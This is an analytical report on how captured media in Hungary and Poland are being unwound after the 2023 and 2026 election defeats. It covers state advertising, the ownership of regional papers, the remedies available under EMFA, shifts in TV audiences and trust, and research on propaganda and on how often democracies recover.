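Tisza's election manifesto promised a temporary moratorium on state advertising in the media, but the government enacted a narrower measure. A decree in force since 19 June 2026 bans purchases under the National Communications Office's existing contracts, through which ministries and state companies had been obliged to buy their advertising. HVG's *A kormány kinyírta a központosított állami kommunikációt* (2026) calls this a kind of loophole, since the government left the contracts in force but banned their use. State bodies may now buy advertising on their own, and the decree's stated purpose is to let them do so as economically as possible until the system is fully reformed.

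The timing suggests that the decree did not cause the collapse. Mediaworks began dismissing staff four days before the decree took effect, and some of the money had stopped long before. The media authority, NMHH, a customer under the old system, has paid the main contractor nothing since April.

That contractor was New Land Media, one of two companies through which the businessman Gyula Balásy handled the state's advertising. In November NMHH published an account of its staff's dealings with the two companies between 2019 and 2026, when it paid them 1.5 billion forints. Employees had repeatedly objected to the proposed list of outlets and asked for others that would reach a campaign's audience better, but the companies rarely agreed. Bede (2026) reports in *Gyakorlatilag a teljes független média tiltólistán volt Balásyéknál* that they would rather offer a larger discount at a favoured outlet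 than any space at the rest. The unfavoured outlets included 24.hu, HVG, *Magyar Narancs* and 444.hu itself, while space in the county dailies was always available.

NMHH's new leaders have an interest in exposing their predecessors, and 444.hu was one of the outlets shut out. Still, the account fits the advertising data and explains why the end of the old contracts did little harm to independent newsrooms, which had hardly any state money to lose.

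Balásy is leaving the business in stages. Police opened an investigation in May on suspicion of misappropriation and money laundering, after he had offered some of his companies to the state. In October he sold a media agency to its founder, who had once worked for Simicska. The agency had grown on government orders (Kolozsi, 2026, *Balásy eladta a NER-es megrendelésekből nagyra nőtt médiaügynökségét*). Two companies he has left continue under new names (atlatszo.hu, 2026, *Balásy Gyula kiszállt két cégéből, amikbe a Fidesz-kormány alatt dőlt a közpénz*). New owners may run them properly, but a blacklist of companies would already be out of date.

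### Poland: twenty dailies without a buyer

Poland had the opposite problem. In 2021 Orlen, the state-controlled oil company, bought the publisher Polska Press and its 20 regional dailies from a German group for 201 million zlotys. The government that took office in December 2023 could therefore replace Orlen's managers without expropriating anybody. The new managers could replace the publisher's managers, and Orlen could then sell the newspapers to an independent owner.

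Orlen had still not sold Polska Press by August 2026. The publisher was struggling to return to profit, so Press.pl's *Polska Press raczej nie zmieni właściciela przed wyborami parlamentarnymi* expected it to stay with Orlen until this parliament ends in 2027. Polska Press partly blames changes to Google's and Meta's algorithms, which it says have significantly affected traffic to its sites. Orlen repeated that month that it wanted to sell. Press.pl's *Orlen twierdzi, że nadal chce sprzedać Polska Press* names the radio and magazine group ZPR Media and the internet portal Wirtualna Polska as companies that earlier reports had linked to a purchase. Orlen had not yet started looking for a permanent new head of the publisher.

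While Polska Press is losing money, it would probably sell for much less than Orlen paid, and managers who approved the sale could expect prosecutors under the next government to question them about the price. Waiting until the company is profitable protects them from that risk. Polska Press's losses also suggest that Mediaworks would have declined somewhat under any government, since regional papers are losing readers and advertising in both Poland and Hungary.

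The delay is still a serious risk. If PiS wins in 2027, it will regain control of Orlen and its 20 newspapers without buying anything or passing a law. Until it sells the papers, Orlen could reduce this risk by giving editors fixed contracts that the publisher's board cannot end over coverage. It could also offer the dailies one at a time to local buyers. That would leave it holding the weakest papers, which may be why it hasn't tried, but Orlen can afford to run the whole group at a loss, so it could sell those papers cheaply.

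### Remedies and their costs

Cutting off state advertising works fast and doesn't require going to court. The usual objection is that it also hurts independent outlets, but how much depends on who was receiving the money. In Hungary the independents had been shut out, so the captured outlets bore nearly all the loss. In a country where ministries had spread their advertising more evenly, a total ban could close a struggling local paper that had never done political favours. A ban also fails against outlets with enough loyal viewers or readers, such as TV Republika in Poland.

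Other measures aimed at the advertising market affect everyone in it. In November 2026 Hungary's new Media Council publicly opposed an advertising tax, warning of serious dangers and objecting that nobody had assessed the tax's effects (Molnár 2026, *Nem támogatja a reklámadót a Médiatanács, súlyos veszélyekre figyelmeztettek*). The council had been in office for only six weeks, and its opposition is an early, modest sign that it will contradict the majority that elected it.

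Competition law is probably of limited use for breaking up KESMA, even though the Orbán government created it by exempting it from competition review. Magyar promised to review the exemption, but competition authorities mainly ask whether a company can raise prices or shut out rivals. When Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the approval of the Polska Press purchase, a Warsaw court upheld it in 2022 on the grounds that protecting press freedom was not the competition authority's job. KESMA did own every county daily, which is a clear monopoly. But by the time a case ended there might be little left to divide, and a county that can barely support one newspaper will not support two after a breakup.

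Hungary's own history is a strong argument against forcing an owner to sell, because the result depends on who buys. When the old Media Council made Axel Springer and Ringier sell titles in 2011, investors friendly to Fidesz bought many of them. In Transylvania, the Orbán government had spent over 13 billion forints building up a media group for Romania's Hungarian minority. In July 2026 Romania's media authority let the group's owner sell the company that controls it to Loránd Turós, who leads the senators of RMDSZ, the minority's main party. The outlets thus passed from Fidesz's influence to another party's politician. Szily (2026), in *Átjátsszák egy RMDSZ-es politikusnak az anyaországi közpénzből létrehozott erdélyi Fidesz-médiát*, and Népszava's *Adják-veszik* (2026) both describe public money ending up as a politician's private property.

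A government that wanted to force sales would have to compensate the owners and write a rule that also applied to its allies, such as a limit on how many titles one group may own. Three days after the election, press-freedom groups in the Media Freedom Rapid Response (MFRR) asked the incoming government to limit media concentration and insisted on "lawful, proportionate and democratic means".

Ownership registers are cheap and don't threaten anyone's property, but they are easy to get around. A register would have accurately listed each of the businessmen who held Orbán's media before KESMA without revealing the arrangement behind their ownership. Hungarian journalists already knew who the owners were. Registers become more useful when anyone can compare them with a list of who received state advertising, because the comparison can show that supposedly unconnected owners all profit from ministry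 money.

Public funds could pay for the local reporting that neither KESMA nor the market now provides, but editors might then fear losing grants as they once feared losing state advertising. A formula, such as a fixed sum for every reporter an outlet employs outside the capital, would protect against this by leaving editors no official to please. The former KESMA weeklies would also qualify, and a government that objected to funding them would be tempted to add conditions. Another protection is to let citizens allocate the money. Hungarians can already assign 1% of their income tax to a charity of their choice, and several independent newsrooms raise money this way. This frees newsrooms from ministers but makes them depend more on their most committed readers, who tend to be partisan.

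### What EMFA requires

The European Media Freedom Act, in force across the EU since August 2025, relies more on disclosure than on limits. Article 6 requires every media company to publish its legal name, the owners whose shares let them influence its strategy, including any state body, and the people who ultimately benefit. Each company must also publish how much state advertising it received in the year. National regulators must keep ownership databases, and Polyák is now responsible for building Hungary's.

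Article 25 requires public bodies to award state advertising through open procedures, using transparent, objective, proportionate and non-discriminatory criteria published in advance. Every year they must publish how much they spent with each outlet. The rule covers state-controlled companies, such as Hungary's national lottery, as well as ministries. Governments may relax part of the reporting duty for local authorities with fewer than 100,000 inhabitants. This gap matters because in a small town the council may be the local paper's biggest advertiser.

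Euronews' *Foglyul ejtés állami reklámokkal* (2026) presents EMFA as a way to prevent the disproportions seen in Hungarian state advertising. EMFA might have exposed them sooner, but Hungarian newsrooms and researchers had documented the pattern for a decade while Orbán kept winning elections. The regulation also does nothing about ownership acquired before it applied. Article 22 makes states assess how new media mergers affect pluralism, which would have required an assessment of KESMA in 2018 but doesn't apply to it now. Article 21 even gives existing owners some protection, because it requires any national measure that affects pluralism or editorial independence to be justified, proportionate and non-discriminatory.

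### Old favourites and new ones

Suppose next year's figures show almost no state advertising in Origo and a great deal in Telex and 444.hu. Orbán's supporters would call that the old system with new beneficiaries, and Magyar's would say the money had finally gone where the readers were. The change in shares could not show which side was right, because either a fair government or a vindictive one would have cut Origo's advertising.

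A fixed standard can settle more of it. For example, a health ministry might spend 100 to tell people over 65 about a free vaccine, through three outlets that charge the same price per person reached.

| Outlet | Share of the over-65 audience | Old government pays | New government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| County paper loyal to the old government | 40% | 90 | 0 |
| Independent news site | 35% | 0 | 80 |
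| Commercial radio station | 25% | 10 | 20 |

If spending followed the audience, the paper would get 40 of the 100 spent, the site 35 and the station 25. By that standard, the old government misallocated 50 and the new one 45. The new government's record is hardly better because it has replaced one favourite with another, even though everybody at the news site is a good journalist who suffered under the old government.

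A sound rule for state advertising is to reach the intended audience at the lowest cost, using audience figures from a body the government doesn't control. If officials follow it, money will regularly go to outlets the government dislikes, which is the easiest sign to check. In Hungary, the rule would mean advertising flu vaccines in the former KESMA county papers, which still reach many older readers. Those papers built their audience partly on years of state money, so the rule rewards past capture to some extent. Updating the figures every year would reduce that advantage as readers moved to other outlets. Letting officials correct for it would bring back the discretion the rule is meant to remove.

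Private advertising offers a second check, which Szeidl and Szucs used, since companies have no reason to waste money on outlets nobody reads. It is a poor guide in the first years after capture ends, when companies that learned to avoid newspapers critical of the old government may be learning to avoid those that supported it.

Whether to exclude outlets that lie from state advertising is a harder question. Index published a forged economic plan during an election campaign, and many voters would be disgusted to see a ministry buy space there. An exclusion could be fair if it followed from a court judgment or a regulator's published ruling, under rules that applied to every outlet and predated the offence. If ministers decide which outlets are too dishonest to advertise in, they will find more dishonesty among their critics, as Tisza's members did when they judged the opposition's nominees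 for the public media board.

The size of the state advertising budget matters as much as how it is divided among outlets. A government that advertises only when it has something to tell people, such as a vaccination date or a new tax form, has little money to reward outlets with, however it chooses them. Much of the Orbán government's advertising spending went on political messages that no citizen needed.

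Under Hungary's June decree, hundreds of state bodies buy advertising separately instead of through one office with one contractor. This makes the spending harder to direct but also harder to monitor, and the decree sets no criteria for choosing where to advertise. Until the promised reform sets them, the annual figures that EMFA requires are the main safeguard. 2027 will be the first full year of spending under the new government.

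Governments can favour news outlets with access as well as money. At Magyar's first press conference after the election, his press chief gave the first questions to outlets that had "survived the past sixteen years". One went to Balázs Kaufmann of 444.hu, whom Magyar publicly thanked. Kaufmann told CJR that he first thought the new leader was "trying to domesticize the free press", but later decided it was only a kind gesture.

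## What captured media leave in their audiences

In 2023 TV Republika, a conservative news channel founded ten years earlier, had 0.2% of viewing, the lowest share among the 38 Polish stations that the audience-measurement company Nielsen monitored (Pyka, *Poland's Fox News*, 2025). In November 2026 its share was 6.53%. WirtualneMedia.pl's *Nowy lider oglądalności, Republika wyprzedziła Polsat i TVP1* (2026) ranks it third in the country, fewer than a thousand viewers behind the private channel TVN and ahead of TVP1, the main public channel.

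Republika's rise began with the takeover of public television (TVP) in December 2023, and much of TVP's news audience left within a few months. TVP can hardly serve the whole public if the people who watched it under the old government don't intend to return.

### Where TVP's viewers went

After PiS captured public television and radio, many Republika journalists moved there in 2016 and 2017. Mikucki's *Copy-Paste* describes later moves from public television to Republika. In late December 2023 Republika hired Danuta Holecka, who had presented TVP's main evening news under PiS. More than 556,000 people watched her first programme there on 29 December. Other TVP presenters followed her, and Republika adopted TVP formats too. TVP's short afternoon bulletin, *Teleexpress*, starts at 5 p.m. Republika's equivalent starts at 4:55, with a presenter who hosted *Teleexpress* until 2023. Viewers who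 switched channels could keep watching familiar presenters at nearly the same time.

Reisner (2024) compared Polish television audiences in the first quarters of 2023 and 2024 in a report for the regulator, KRRiT, *Informacja o widowni telewizyjnej w Polsce w I kwartale 2024 roku*. The table shows her figures beside the latest monthly figures from WirtualneMedia.pl.

| Share of all viewing | Jan–Mar 2023 | Jan–Mar 2024 | Nov 2025 | Nov 2026 |
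|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVP Info (public news channel) | 4.64% | 1.40% | 1.63% | 2.20% |
| TV Republika | 0.10% | 3.22% | 5.49% | 6.53% |
| TVN24 (private news channel) | 4.84% | 6.98% | 4.61% | 5.26% |

The viewers TVP lost after the takeover did not all move to Republika. In the first quarter, TVP Info lost 3.24 points and Republika gained 3.12, but TVN24 also gained 2.14, and TVP's channels together lost 6.1. In surveys by the polling institute CBOS, the share of people who named TVP as their main television news source fell from 28% in 2023 to 13% in 2024, while Republika's share rose from 0.1% to 5%. Even if all of Republika's new followers had come from TVP, they would account for only a third of the people TVP lost.

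Republika also kept growing after the move was over. According to Nielsen, its annual share rose from 3.24% in 2024 to 5.23% in 2025, and it did best around the 2025 presidential election. A fact-checker told Pyka that Republika had attracted "anti-establishment" viewers who had not watched television before. TVP Info has been recovering too, and grew faster than any other top-twenty channel in the year to November 2026. But Republika also grew that year, so TVP Info has probably not been winning back the viewers it lost to Republika.

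Pyka interviewed one of them, a 75-year-old called Halina who used to get her news almost entirely from TVP. She finds the new TVP judgemental towards conservatives and would stay with Republika even if PiS returned to power, because she values its independence from the state. One viewer proves very little, but her complaint does not come only from the old propaganda. The fact-checking organisation Demagog found that the new TVP regularly omitted information inconvenient to the government. Republika is also unbalanced, and Demagog found that PiS politicians made up over 58% of the guests on its flagship news programme in October 2024.

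### Trust in public television

CBOS regularly asks Poles whether TVP does its job well or badly. In March 2014, under an earlier Tusk government, 82% said well. By April 2023, after more than seven years of PiS government, the figure was 39%.

Capture explains only part of TVP's fall, because opinions of private television worsened too. Over the same period TVN dropped from 80% to 52%, though PiS had spent years attacking it. Polsat, the least controversial of the big broadcasters, dropped from 79% to 66%. If any broadcaster would have lost roughly the 13 points that Polsat did, capture accounts for about 30 points of TVP's fall.

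CBOS's *Ocena mediów* (2024) reports the first poll on TVP after the takeover. In April 2024, 42% of respondents rated TVP well, only three points more than a year before. The share rating it badly changed more, falling from 45% to 28%, while the share with no opinion almost doubled to 30%. Most of those who stopped rating TVP badly seem to have become undecided.

The political pattern also reversed. In 2023, CBOS found that 67% of right-wing respondents rated TVP well and 73% of left-wing respondents rated it badly. A year later, 49% of left-wing respondents rated it well, compared with 35% of right-wing respondents. Approval among voters of the three governing groups was moderate, at 47 to 52%. PiS voters split almost evenly, with 39% positive and 37% negative. Only voters of the far-right Confederation clearly rejected TVP, with 59% negative and 13% positive.

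A swing like that suggests that many people were rating whoever controlled the newsroom. But the same minister took over Polish Radio on the same day, and PiS voters approved of it by 47% to 18%. Among every party's voters, more people approved of it than disapproved. The comparison is rough, because Poles know the radio's news less well and half of them had no opinion, but it suggests that conservatives did not reject every institution the new government had taken over.

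Later polls show a slow recovery from a low base. The pollster IBRiS, cited by Notes from Poland, found that trust in public media rose from 25% in 2023 to 31% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, while distrust fell from 62% to 48%. In July 2026 SW Research asked 804 people to compare the credibility of public media with that of the PiS years. Do Rzeczy's *Media publiczne bardziej wiarygodne niż za PiS?* (2026) reports that 36.6% found them more credible, 31.6% saw no difference and 22.7% found them less credible. Do Rzeczy, a conservative weekly, stressed that 54.3% saw no improvement, but 68.2% saw no decline.

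KRRiT, whose leaders PiS appointed, commissioned a less flattering survey in May 2026. Puzyr (2026) reports in *Czy media publiczne są wiarygodne?* that 54.7% of respondents said public media were biased and tried to impose opinions, while only 19.8% said they presented a variety of views. KRRiT has an interest in that result, but people can think TVP is biased and still think it has improved.

### How far broadcasts change minds

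Polish polls cannot show whether the old TVP persuaded its viewers or attracted people who already agreed with it. To tell these effects apart, researchers need a case in which people's access to channels varied by chance.

When Russia held a parliamentary election in December 1999, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and its signal reached about three-quarters of the population. Among places with similar size, income and other characteristics, it was largely an accident which ones could receive NTV. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared the election results in places with and without the signal. It found that NTV cut the vote for the government's party, Unity, by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

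Those are effects of being able to receive the channel. In the survey that Enikolopov and colleagues used alongside the election results, 73% of respondents could receive NTV and 61% watched it. If only people with the signal watched, about five in six of them did, so the effect on a viewer's chance of voting for Unity was closer to 11 points.

Opinions about Unity were unusually easy to change because the party was only a few months old. Before the election, 11% of respondents who stated a voting intention planned to vote for it, and afterwards 28% reported having done so. Few Poles or Hungarians were that unsure about PiS or Fidesz after years of their rule. Russians also had fewer alternatives, since those without NTV had only national channels friendly to the government. Poles could watch TVN throughout the PiS years, and Hungarians had RTL. For other countries, the Russian result is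 most useful as an estimate of how much an independent channel matters. It suggests that TVP would have helped PiS considerably more if TVN had not existed.

President Hugo Chávez regularly made every broadcast channel in Venezuela, public and private, carry his speeches live, but cable channels were exempt. *The Limits of Propaganda* (Knight and Tribin, 2019) uses detailed ratings to show that many viewers switched off or moved to cable when a speech began. These losses were concentrated among people who had been watching channels critical of Chávez, so the remaining audience was friendlier to him than the audience before the speech.

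Most Poles could also switch channels after 2015, and by 2023 most people watching TVP's evening news liked it. The same freedom limits the restored TVP, because when its bulletins changed, viewers who had stayed for the old ones could leave as easily as Chávez's opponents had. Venezuela's government also replaced a popular opposition channel, RCTV, with a state channel on the same frequency in 2007. In a later paper, Knight and Tribin found that RCTV's viewers did not simply stay with the new channel, and that many who could receive Globovision, the remaining opposition channel, moved to it.

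### Beliefs that outlast a regime

Losing an audience matters more if its beliefs outlast the propaganda, and the most worrying evidence that they may comes from Germany. *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked a representative sample of Germans about Jews. It counted people as committed anti-Semites if they gave extreme answers to a whole series of questions. More than fifty years after Nazi rule ended, they were two to three times as common among Germans who grew up under it as in the population as a whole. Both older and younger Germans were less hostile, so old age cannot explain the result.

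The Nazis controlled the schools, the youth organisations and all the media at once, and their lasting effect was on children. The length of their rule does not set the case apart, since their twelve years in power fall between PiS's eight and Fidesz's sixteen. TVP's admirers are mostly older people who formed their views long before 2015. Hungary comes a little closer to the Nazi case, because a child who started school in 2010 was educated entirely under Orbán, whose government centralised schools and rewrote the curriculum. Yet pollsters before the 2026 election found Fidesz weakest among voters under 30, who had plenty of other sources of information.

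One finding does apply more widely. The effect was largest among people from districts that had voted for anti-Semitic parties before 1914, so the propaganda worked best where the prejudice already existed. A captured broadcaster that spends years blaming migrants or Brussels will probably have the largest lasting effect on people who half believed the message at the start.

Germany's division allows a second test. *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 to compare how much responsibility East and West Germans thought the state should take for people's financial security. East Germans wanted more from the state, even after allowing for their lower incomes. The gap was closing, and at that pace it would take 20 to 40 years to disappear. About a third of the narrowing came from older people dying and younger people reaching adulthood, and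 the rest came from people changing their minds.

The forecast of 20 to 40 years should not be applied to Poland or Hungary, because East Germans lived for four decades in a system that gave them their jobs, housing and childcare, and their views on the state came from far more than television. The split between the two causes is more useful, because it means that even after four decades under that system, most of the adjustment came from adults who changed their minds.

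Most East Germans could also get news from West German television. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) found in surveys from the late 1980s that young East Germans who could receive the western channels were more satisfied with the regime than those around Dresden, where the signal did not reach. This was probably because people watched for entertainment, which made life in East Germany more bearable.

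### Offering better news to people who have not asked for it

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested the demand for uncensored news. They followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave some of them free software that bypassed China's internet censorship. Nearly half of those students never used it. Almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

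The researchers then spent four months encouraging some of the students to read foreign news, partly by paying for correct answers to quizzes based on it. These students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. They learned about events that censors had suppressed, trusted their government less and became more pessimistic about the economy. Their roommates learned a little from them. Chen and Yang concluded that the students had underestimated how valuable the news would be, and that temporary encouragement could correct this.

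Hungary had no such barrier, and anyone could read its critical news sites for free. Many readers of the pro-government county papers evidently didn't look for them, which is consistent with the students' initial lack of interest. The remedy that worked for the students fits Poland less well, because conservative Poles already have a firm opinion of TVP. The students had no firm opinion of the foreign press, so a few months were enough for them to form a good one.

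An American experiment with habitual viewers is closer to their situation. In *Consuming cross-cutting media causes learning and moderates attitudes* (2022), Broockman and Kalla recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, and offered about 40% of them $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours a week of its more liberal rival CNN during September 2020. By the end of the month, these viewers knew more about subjects that Fox had neglected, such as the severity of the pandemic. Their policy views had shifted somewhat, they thought less well of Donald Trump, and they were less sure that Fox would tell them if Trump did something wrong. After the payments ended, most went back to Fox, and two months later the effects had largely disappeared.

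The volunteers had agreed to take part for pay, so they may have been more open-minded than other Fox viewers, and they had chosen a private channel instead of inheriting a state one. Even so, the study is the best available guide to Halina and others like her. It suggests that loyal viewers learn from a rival channel while they watch it, but that persuading them to keep watching is harder. The Beijing students may have kept reading because they had no favourite news source to return to, whereas viewers in Poland have Republika.

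### What a restored broadcaster can win back

TVP has so far been more successful at regaining trust than at regaining its audience. The Reuters Institute found in 2026 that 25% of Poles got news offline from TVP each week, which it described as relatively unchanged since the takeover. In its 2025 survey, TVP's trust score had risen by four points while many established outlets lost ground. Trust in Polish news as a whole then fell from 47% to 39% after a bitter presidential election, a drop that no single broadcaster can do much about.

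The easiest people to win back are the former critics who became undecided after the takeover, because they have no grievance against the new managers and no loyalty to Republika. TVP can also reach people who would never choose its news channel, TVP Info. TVP2, which carries mostly entertainment, was the most-watched channel in Poland in November 2026, with three times the share of TVP Info. A short, plain bulletin between two popular programmes gives conservative viewers some of the exposure to other news that Broockman and Kalla had to pay for, and it can keep doing so for years. The bulletin would have to be fair, because those viewers can change channel as quickly as Chávez's opponents did.

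TVP's rating is very unlikely to return to the 82% of 2014. Opinions of Polsat and TVN have fallen too, and Republika now has a terrestrial frequency, TVP's former stars and a foundation that collects donations from its viewers. Many of those viewers would come back to TVP only for the programmes they used to get. TVP could win them over by flattering them like this, but it would stop being independent.

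Hungary's public broadcaster may permanently lose fewer conservative viewers than TVP, because most of Orbán's private outlets depended on state money and have been shrinking since it stopped. But its 44-day break in news was far longer than TVP's, which gave viewers more time to get used to other sources.

The party split in CBOS's ratings would be a better measure of success than the share of viewers who return, which depends partly on what TVP's rivals offer. In April 2023 the right liked TVP and the left did not. By April 2024, four months after the government changed, the reverse was true. If approval rose among PiS voters while Tusk was still in office, or held up among Tusk's voters after a PiS victory, that would be evidence that Poles had begun to judge TVP by its programmes.

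## How often capture ends and how long recovery lasts

Almost every restoration described so far began when a government lost an election. Ecuador is a partial exception, since the president who closed its media regulator was Correa's chosen successor. How long capture lasts therefore depends largely on how often such governments leave office. The best counts cover whole political systems rather than broadcasters, but governments that weaken democracy usually attack the media too. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that media censorship had worsened in 32 of the 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025.

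### How researchers count reversals

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) identifies every case since 1900 in which a country became less democratic and then turned around. The report comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden that asks thousands of country experts to rate political institutions and turns their answers into scores. It identifies the cases using V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, freedom of association and access to independent information.

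A decline begins when the score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts as an episode only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends when the score rises by 0.03 in a single year or by 0.10 over five years, or when it stays almost flat for five years. The same rules in reverse identify a recovery. If a recovery starts within five years of the end of a decline, the two count as one turnaround. The researchers call the five-year limit arbitrary but reasonable, because most countries hold an election in that time. A turnaround is U-shaped if the final score is within 0.10 of the original one.

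Argentina shows how much the limit matters. Its score fell from 0.52 before the 1966 coup to 0.1 under the generals, then reached 0.57 in 1974, after elections. That counts as a U-shaped turnaround. The dictatorship of 1976 to 1983 lasted about as long, but the recovery that followed does not count because it began six years after the decline ended.

Marina Nord's updated figures for 1900 to 2023 include 198 episodes of decline, of which 102 (52%) turned around. In the published version of the study (2025), the share for the last 30 years is 73%.

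The recent share of 70% is probably too high as a forecast. It counts only finished episodes since the mid-1990s, of which 32 of 46 had turned around. The 2024 version left out 40 declines that were still under way in 2022, and the most durable captures are the ones that haven't ended. If none of those 40 ever turned around, the share would be 32 of 86, or 37%. The true figure should lie between 37% and 70%.

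Speed also seems to matter. According to *U-turns* (2025), a V-Dem Institute policy brief, successful reversals stopped the decline about four years after it began, on average, and started to undo it after about six. Among countries where democracy had broken down, none regained its old level after more than a decade of decline, with the possible exception of Bolivia. V-Dem has classed Hungary since 2018 as an electoral autocracy, which holds elections that are not free and fair. It dates the country's decline from 2009, so a full recovery there would be close to unprecedented.

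### How long recoveries last

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, used V-Dem's data to study whether democratic recoveries last. They looked only at countries that had returned to a V-Dem score of at least 0.5, and counted a recovery as lasting if the score did not fall by more than 0.05 over the next five years. About four in five recoveries before 1994 lasted by this measure. Of the 21 since then, only those in Mali and Malawi did, and both countries ceased to be democracies in the sixth year.

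The headline figure is that nearly 90% of 21 recent recoveries failed. Five of them were completed in 2022, the last year of the data, which was too recent to judge. Leaving those out gives 14 failures in 16, or 88%. Recoveries completed between 2018 and 2021 also had less than five full years of data, so the real share may be somewhat lower.

Both findings can be true because a country that recovers and then relapses counts as both a turnaround and a failure, and counts as another turnaround if it recovers again. Argentina alone had five turnarounds between 1930 and 1974 because it kept relapsing. V-Dem's total also includes many countries that were never democratic. Of the 68 U-shaped turnarounds up to 2022, 36 began and ended below 0.5.

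The two groups of researchers also use different criteria. A country that recovers to 0.70 and then falls to 0.64 fails the five-year test, but V-Dem would not yet record a new episode of decline. Some of the 14 failures may therefore be small declines in countries that are still democracies.

A third count, Somer and McCoy's *Alarm or Caution?* (2026), avoids some of these problems by following 25 named democracies that have declined since 1990. Four regained their original level, and only Sri Lanka has kept it for more than five years. Six began to recover and then slid again. Experts disagree even about the successes. Somer and McCoy count Poland as recovered, while V-Dem still places it below its 2015 level. Bianchi and colleagues use Sri Lanka as an example of failed recovery, because the president elected in 2015 to limit the powers of his office tried three years later to make his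 autocratic predecessor prime minister. Four days before Orbán lost, Somer and McCoy also listed Hungary among nine countries where democracy was still eroding.

Bianchi and colleagues give three reasons recoveries fail. Loyalists of the old government stay entrenched in their posts. New leaders inherit enlarged powers and have little reason to give them up. Foreign governments now support democracy with less money and pressure than they did in the 1990s.

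Zambia is an example of a new government tempted to keep the powers it inherited. Hakainde Hichilema, whom the previous government had jailed for treason, won the presidency in 2021 and soon decriminalised criticism of the president. As the economy stayed weak and discontent grew, his government stopped opposition parties from organising and introduced a cybercrime law so intrusive that the US embassy warned American citizens about it. By 2025 V-Dem had reclassified Zambia as an electoral autocracy.

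Defeated leaders can also come back. Telex's *We were deceiving ourselves* (2026) quotes a source close to Orbán, according to whom he expected in the summer of 2025 that if he lost, the political climate would turn in his favour by autumn 2026, because he thought Magyar was too inexperienced to govern. He had not expected to lose by so much.

### What recovers in the media

V-Dem also scores individual aspects of media freedom. Among the eighteen countries that were becoming more democratic in 2025, government censorship had eased in eleven, harassment of journalists in ten and self-censorship in eight. Poland improved on all three. A change counted only if it was at least half a point, on a scale that runs from 0 to 4 for most indicators, and exceeded the margin of uncertainty.

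| Aspect of media freedom | Worse, of 44 declining countries | Better, of 18 recovering countries |
|---|---|---|
| Government censorship | 32 | 11 |
| Self-censorship | 26 | 8 |
| Harassment of journalists | 23 | 10 |
| Bias towards the government | 25 | 7 or fewer |
| Range of political views in the media | 22 | 7 or fewer |
| Willingness to criticise the government | 21 | 7 or fewer |

The last three rows give upper limits because Nord and colleagues list only the 20 most frequent improvements, and those aspects are not among them. The least frequent improvement on the list occurred in seven countries.

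This pattern is not surprising, because a new government can stop threatening journalists on its first day, while balanced and critical coverage depends on owners, editors and money, which change slowly. The evidence is weak, though, because the ratings are experts' judgements and there are only 18 countries. Zambia is also among the countries where censorship had eased, because V-Dem compares 2025 with the start of the recovery, and Zambia's later crackdown had not reversed all of the gain.

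### Why the Polish and Hungarian governments lost

Both governments had already won elections with captured media, PiS in 2019 and Fidesz in 2014, 2018 and 2022. Conditions present at those elections therefore cannot by themselves explain the later defeats.

Independent outlets such as TVN in Poland and RTL in Hungary were present every time, but they still mattered because they could break a story. In February 2024 the news site 444.hu reported that Hungary's president, Katalin Novák, had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up child abuse at a children's home. Novák resigned eight days later. Péter Magyar, then a little-known Fidesz insider whose former wife had countersigned the pardon as justice minister, broke with the party in an interview on the YouTube channel Partizán. The interview drew more than two million views in a country of under ten million people. Fidesz's outlets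 could not keep the story from the party's own voters, perhaps because child abuse upsets people of every party.

That interview is also the best evidence that social media mattered, though view counts don't show how people voted. Hungarians also used Facebook and YouTube in 2022, when Fidesz won easily. But in autumn 2025, Google and Meta, Facebook's owner, stopped selling political advertising in the EU. This probably hurt Fidesz most, because it had the most money to spend.

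Campaigning in person changed much more. The opposition coalitions that lost to Orbán rarely left the larger cities. Magyar, whom public television either ignored or attacked, spent most of two years in the countryside and sometimes held rallies in six to eight villages a day. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, estimates that he reached hundreds of thousands of people. Village rallies reach people who would never open a critical website, and they need no broadcast licence. Ésik (2026), in *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán*, credits him with winning over Orbán voters who were tired of corruption and poor results.

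The economy had also changed. Hungarian inflation peaked above 25% in early 2023, the highest in the EU, and growth afterwards was very weak. Voters could see the rising prices for themselves. Michigan Public's *Orbán's defeat is a win for democracy and a warning to Trump* (2026) describes a campaign about economic problems and corruption that brought out a record number of voters. Orbán asked them to think about war and Brussels instead, but The Elephant's *Viktor Orbán's election loss shows the limits of his propaganda machine* (2026) reports that 43% of Fidesz's own voters did not believe one of the themes he had stressed in his state-of-the-nation speech.

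Fidesz's control of the media may even have hurt its campaign. *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail*, by the Budapest research institute Political Capital, describes the 2026 campaign as partly "self-disinformation". A loyal press leaves out bad news about a government, so the government's leaders may not learn in time that their message has stopped working.

The defeat was narrower in Poland. PiS still came first in October 2023, but its share of the vote fell to 35%, from 44% in 2019, and it had no allies to govern with. The three opposition lists won 248 of 460 seats, on a turnout of 74%. Inflation had passed 18% that February, and Donald Tusk toured the country and led two huge marches in Warsaw.

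Carothers and Carrier (2025), in *Democratic Recovery After Significant Backsliding*, compared Poland with Brazil, Senegal and Zambia. They found two common causes of the governments' defeats. Civic groups could still tell citizens about the damage to their democracy, and opposition parties built coalitions and appealed beyond their usual supporters. But all four governments lost, so the comparison cannot show how often the same tactics fail. Turkey's opposition united behind one candidate in 2023 and still lost, despite inflation far above Poland's.

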